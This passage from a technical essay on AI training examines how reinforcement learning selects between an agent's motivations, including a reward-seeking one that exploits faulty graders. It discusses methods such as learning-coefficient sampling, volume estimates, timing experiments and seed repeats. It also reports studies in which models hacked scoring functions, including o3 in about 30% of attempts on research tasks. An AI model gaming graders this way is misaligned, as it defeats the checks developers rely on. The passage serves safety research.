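| Different tasks for each agent | about 180,000 |
| Same tasks, but each agent has its own luck | about 90,000 |
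| Same tasks, with identical outcomes wherever the agents act alike | about 400 |
| Only tasks already known to have faulty tests | about 18 |

The figure of 90,000 assumes that half of the variance in reward comes from differences between tasks. It is more realistic than 400, because two agents' episodes can diverge after a single different word. Running 180,000 episodes with each agent would use as many episodes as 360 updates, or 3.6% of the run. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap will exceed two standard errors only half the time, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about twice as many episodes.

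Testing only the faulty tasks takes little compute because the difference there is 0.2, a hundred times the average gap. The developer would first have to find those tasks, perhaps by auditing a random sample. If 1% of tasks are faulty, an audit of 2,500 would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. But testing only the faulty tasks misses any difference on the other 99%, where the disadvantage of guessing how the grader works could cancel almost the whole gap. Detecting that would require the comparison across all tasks, which takes much more compute.

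Prompts can also mislead, because an instruction to maximise the score might make the agent check its work more carefully, which would raise its reward for reasons that have little to do with its motivation. The developer can test for this by writing several versions of each instruction and comparing their rewards. If two wordings of A differ by 0.01 in reward, a difference of 0.002 between A and B means very little.

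### Measuring the noise along one direction

The gradient noise scale of the whole model is too coarse here, so the developer needs the noise in the direction that separates the two motivations. With two fine-tuned models, that direction $u$ is the difference between their parameters, scaled to length one. The developer can then take episodes from the current checkpoint, shift the parameters $w$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ along $u$, and compute how much more or less likely each episode becomes:

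$$s_i = (r_i - b)\,\frac{\log \pi_{w+\epsilon u}(i) - \log \pi_w(i)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $\pi_w(i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to its own words and actions in episode $i$, $r_i$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The average of $s_i$ is the push towards B, and its spread is the noise. Estimating both requires two evaluations of each episode and no new training.

A thousand episodes would usually be enough to estimate the spread to within a few percent, although rare episodes with very large values could make the estimate less accurate. The push is much harder to measure, and for an agent that rarely acts on B, measuring it could take nearly the whole run. Dividing the gap from the previous measurement by the distance between the A and B models takes less compute and gives the average slope of the reward along the straight path between them. The slope at the current checkpoint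 could still be much larger or smaller than this average.

The direction $u$ may be wrong, because two fine-tuned models differ in style and in many accidental ways, as well as in motivation. If two models fine-tuned for A on different examples end up as far apart as the A and B models, most of $u$ is probably accidental, and the developer should average over several pairs. The developer can also move the parameters gradually from A to B and check whether the behaviour changes smoothly. If the model stops working halfway, the straight line doesn't describe any path that training could take.

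### Sampling for the local learning coefficient

Volume is the hardest quantity to estimate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed a practical way to estimate the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. A sampler starts at the trained parameters $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the loss gradient, a random kick and a pull back towards $w^*$. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of the sampled networks and $n$ is the number of examples, the estimate is

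$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\log n}\left[\bar{L} - L(w^*)\right].$$

The loss of a simple solution rises little when its parameters change slightly, so $\hat{\lambda}$ is low. For one parameter with loss $x^2$ and no term pulling the samples back toward the solution, the average loss of the samples is $\log n/(2n)$, and the formula gives $\hat{\lambda} = 1/2$, which is correct.

Drawing 5,000 samples takes about as much compute as 5,000 ordinary training steps. But the average loss of the samples must be measured very precisely. With ten million examples, $n/\log n$ is about 620,000, so a difference of 50 in $\lambda$ corresponds to only 0.00008 nats in that average.

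The answer is also difficult to check. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that no theorem guarantees that such samplers converge in neural networks, and that the exact value of $\lambda$ is intractable for most of them. It can be calculated for deep linear networks, which have many layers but compute only a linear function. Lau and colleagues found that their method was accurate on these networks with up to 100 million parameters. Using minibatches removes the guarantee that the estimates are unbiased, but *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports close agreement with a stricter and much slower sampler on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons.

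Researchers have since used these methods on much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) covers Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and uses a version of them that adapts the step size for each parameter. Other researchers have used related methods on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. However, a sampler's estimates may still be wrong even if it can run on models this large.

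Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that with the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The samples were therefore no longer close to the network whose volume they were supposed to measure. When the researchers made the pull toward the original weights strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected the pull and gave almost no information about the loss.

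They then studied one component of the model at a time, within a region where the predictions barely changed. The ordinary curvature of the loss explained nearly all of the estimate there. But the estimate kept rising as they gave the loss more weight relative to the pull. Over the upper part of the range, it grew roughly as the 0.6 power of that weight, so a hundredfold increase in the weight would multiply the estimate by about 16. Because the estimate did not level off, it is hard to say which value is $\lambda$. A developer could compare the A and B models at several settings and trust the result only if the same model comes out simpler every time.

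*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that giving the loss more weight in the sampler keeps the samples close to the solution and reduces bias, but also makes the estimate noisier because the samples move less. With too little weight, the sampler can cross into another basin. That would be especially bad when comparing motivations, because the estimate for A might include networks that act on B.

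### Estimating $\lambda$ for an agent

In RL, running the sampler also requires an estimate of how much reward a slightly altered agent would earn. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the free energy formula to RL, with regret in place of loss. It allows a learner to reuse old episodes by giving more weight to those that the altered agent would be more likely to produce. This reweighting may work poorly for a coding agent. If the alteration changes the probability of each token by about 5%, up or down at random, the weight of a 10,000-token episode typically changes by a factor of about 150. A few episodes would then dominate the average, and the developer would probably have to generate new episodes.

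Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a simplified version of the cheese maze with no inner walls. In the setting they studied most, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of episodes and placed at random in the rest. Agents first moved up or left with equal probability, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on a shortest path there, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 seeds, the average estimate of $\lambda$ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The corner-seeking agents were therefore simpler than the cheese-seeking ones, with a $\lambda$ about 200 lower, as an explanation based on volume would predict.

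These are the closest existing measurements to a comparison of $\lambda$ between two goals, but the estimates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 47 for the corner-seeking agents and 85 for the cheese-seeking ones. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 50 between A and B would take about 7 to 23 trained copies of each. The estimate also fell gradually during the last phase even though the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so the same goal can have a different $\lambda$ depending on how long the network has been training.

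Reward scale also complicates the conversion from reward to nats. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gap in the formula ten times larger but doesn't change $\lambda$, so the predicted crossover comes more than ten times sooner. Yet the actual run would hardly change under RL methods that rescale rewards before each update, including the usual form of GRPO. Elliott and colleagues treat exactly how their formula relates to gradient-based training as an open question.

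### Estimating the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume itself instead of how fast it shrinks. They pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance at which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by 0.01 nats on average. They repeat this for many directions, usually 100, and combine the distances into a volume. This takes much less compute than running a sampler for several passes through the data. They used it on networks with 4,810, 3.4 million and 31 million parameters.

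Volume depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of parameters, so a few very flat directions account for almost all of it, and random directions nearly always miss them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the plain estimate is, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that Adam already stores during training. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat a larger result as more accurate. But they don't know how far their best estimates are from the true volume.

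For comparison, the 20,000 nats that favour B after ten million examples are only about 8,700 orders of magnitude. An error of even one million orders of magnitude would be more than a hundred times larger. Some of the error may cancel when a developer compares two similar models, but only if the method misses about the same amount for each.

The method also measures only the region around one network. Motivation A might occupy many separate regions, and the odds of A versus B depend on the total volume of each one's regions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This measurement would be much closer to what a forecaster wants, but it remains a proposal. For now, volume estimates are better suited to comparing small networks than to predicting which motivation a production run will produce.

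### Timing a change in behaviour

A developer can measure how quickly training moves a model from one motivation to another instead of estimating volume. For example, they could continue the real run from both the A model and the B model, and regularly check how each behaves on held-out tasks with faulty tests. The run has little slack between A and B if the two models soon behave alike, and a lot if each keeps its original motivation to the end.

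This would also help show which update rule the optimiser resembles. Under the natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, an agent that starts at 1% B would reach about 7% after 1,000 updates, but under the plain policy gradient it would still be at about 1%. A tenth of a run might be enough to distinguish the two rules, whereas waiting for the two agents to meet could take longer than the whole run. The developer wouldn't know the learning rate in these units, so they would need to start agents at several different shares of B and compare how fast their log-odds move.

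A more controlled version uses a harmless behaviour in place of a motivation. Suppose the agent ends 1% of its programs with a particular comment. The developer adds a small bonus for the comment and counts the updates until it becomes common. In the same run, unrelated habits that also start at about 1% could receive bonuses of different sizes. This would give a curve showing how large an advantage must be before training acts on it. With 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 1, a habit that starts at 1% reaches 50% if the bonus is about 0.0005 under the natural rule, or about 0.011 under the plain rule. The gap of 0.002 in the coding example lies between these values, which is why the choice of rule matters so much there.

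In a discussion of the behavioral selection model, a commenter suggested testing whether a model is a reward-seeker by rewarding an arbitrary or undesirable behaviour and timing how long the model takes to find it. The test would be more informative if a developer told one copy of the model about the reward and left another to discover it. A reward-seeker that knows about the reward should collect it almost immediately. The copy that doesn't know has to learn the behaviour through updates, so its speed is a better measure of slack.

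The weakness of this method is that a comment may be much easier to change than a motivation. A comment is a few words at the end of an episode, whereas a motivation can affect planning, tool use and what the agent tells the user. The curve is therefore most useful as an optimistic estimate of what training can do. If a bonus of 0.002 can't make the agent add a comment, it probably can't give the agent a new motivation either. Adding bonuses may also teach the model to pay more attention to how it is graded, so the developer should run this experiment on a copy that will never be deployed.

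### Repeating the run with different seeds

The most direct way to see what a training process might produce is to run it several times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data and, in pretraining, the initial parameters. If the runs score the same in training but behave differently elsewhere, training reward alone didn't determine the behaviour.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from zero to 66.2%. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine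 Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found similar differences in areas including medical imaging, where models that did equally well on standard tests performed differently under more unusual conditions.

Pretraining may be more consistent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Performance and internal representations developed similarly in most runs, with a few outliers. The models were small, and the comparisons covered language skills, not motivations.

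In RL, agents that reach training phases at different times can have different goals when training stops. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve settings and found that the agents moved from one phase to the next at different times. In one setting, some agents went through a corner-seeking phase and others skipped it. If a developer had stopped all of these runs at the same update, some agents might have been seeking the corner and others the cheese, even though all of them would have ended up seeking the cheese with more training.

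A handful of runs can't rule out an uncommon result. If 12 runs all produce A, the chance of B in the next run could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. A developer would need 59 runs without a B to lower that limit to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%. Mingard and colleagues could train between 10,000 and a million networks because theirs were tiny. For a large model, the developer might repeat only the last part of the RL run, or use smaller models, which may behave differently.

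Runs with different seeds can also agree because they all start from the same pretrained model and hardly move. In the coding example, an agent that starts at 1% B ends at about 1.2% with almost every seed under the plain policy gradient. Someone who saw only these runs might mistake this agreement for strong selection for A, although B earns more. The developer can distinguish the two cases with the timing experiment, since an agent that starts with B would keep B. To measure the slack left by pretraining as well, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining.

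### Whether pretraining leaves less slack than RL

Carlsmith guessed in 2023 that pretraining has less slack than RL. Pretraining is better able to act on small loss differences because its comparisons are less noisy and it doesn't depend on the model trying a behaviour first.

The amount of information differs too. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero started, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Thinking Machines estimated that R1-Zero's RL run supplied 5.3 million bits. RL has grown since then. For its V3.2 model (2025), DeepSeek reports a compute budget for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, of more than 10% of the pretraining budget. But extra computation doesn't necessarily reduce slack in proportion, because it may go into longer episodes, which don't supply more scores.

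Evidence from reward hacking suggests that slack in RL varies greatly between behaviours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of attempts on one set of research tasks, but only 0.7% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. o3 could therefore exploit a grader when the opportunity was obvious, but we can't tell from these figures how many opportunities it missed during training.

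MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to a test of learning. They told a model about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own RL runs that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to hack them. This fits the pattern in *Countdown-Code* that RL can act strongly on a hack the model already knows about but may miss one it never tries. These experiments don't measure the rate at which models learn new hacks in ordinary production runs, and developers rarely publish enough detail to calculate it.

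Carlsmith's guess therefore seems right for rare behaviours, but less clear for common ones. It may also matter less than it sounds. A network that predicts text well has to predict what many kinds of people would write, whatever motivation it might later have as an agent. If A and B lead to the same predictions, pretraining has no loss gap to act on, however little slack it leaves, but pretraining can still make one of them much more common before RL begins.

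### What outsiders can't measure

Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can test its behaviour in new situations, but can't measure the loss gap, because that requires the training tasks and the graders, including the graders' faults. Outsiders also usually lack the batch sizes, the number of updates and the checkpoints, and they can't repeat the run.

An outsider with access to the weights could estimate $\lambda$ or a local volume, but both depend on the data used to judge whether the network has changed, and substitute data can be misleading. Ji and colleagues compared their estimates for the parts of Pythia-1B with how much each part mattered to the model's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The researchers could study Pythia's development because its makers took the unusual step of releasing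 154 checkpoints from the training run.

Without releasing its data, a developer could make outside estimates much more useful by publishing the share of tasks with known grader faults, the extra reward available on those tasks, the number of episodes and the hacking rate at several checkpoints. Outsiders could then roughly calculate effective updates, but they would still have to trust the developer to have found most of the faults.

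### Whether a built model is a good substitute

The main objection to the procedure is that a model built to have a motivation may differ from one that acquires it in training. A model instructed to maximise its score may only be imitating a reward-seeker. It has to work out what a reward-seeker would do, which takes reasoning that a real one might not need. It might also refuse to use hacks that it considers clearly wrong. Either difference could easily change its average reward by more than 0.002.

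Fine-tuning has a similar problem. A few thousand examples may change how the agent describes its aims but leave most of its habits unchanged. Further RL could then remove the new motivation quickly, and the developer would overestimate how easily training changes a motivation that developed over a long run. The volume around the fine-tuned model may also be unrepresentative. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower estimates of $\lambda$ in an image classifier, even among networks with almost no training loss. A hastily fine-tuned B model might therefore look more complex than A only because of how the developer trained it.

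A developer can at least check how much this matters by building each motivation in several ways, such as with prompts, written demonstrations, and RL on a grader that rewards it. If three versions of B differ from one another as much as they differ from A, the measurements mostly reflect how the models were built. The objection applies less to the timing and bonus experiments when they start from the run's own checkpoints, and it doesn't apply to repeated runs, which don't use built models.

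A developer could best test the whole procedure by estimating the slack in a small RL run, forecasting how often it will end in A or B, and then repeating the run enough times to check. Elliott and colleagues could observe every change of goal because their maze had only 14,520 possible states. For a coding agent, the developer would also need a reliable way to tell A from B at the end of each run.
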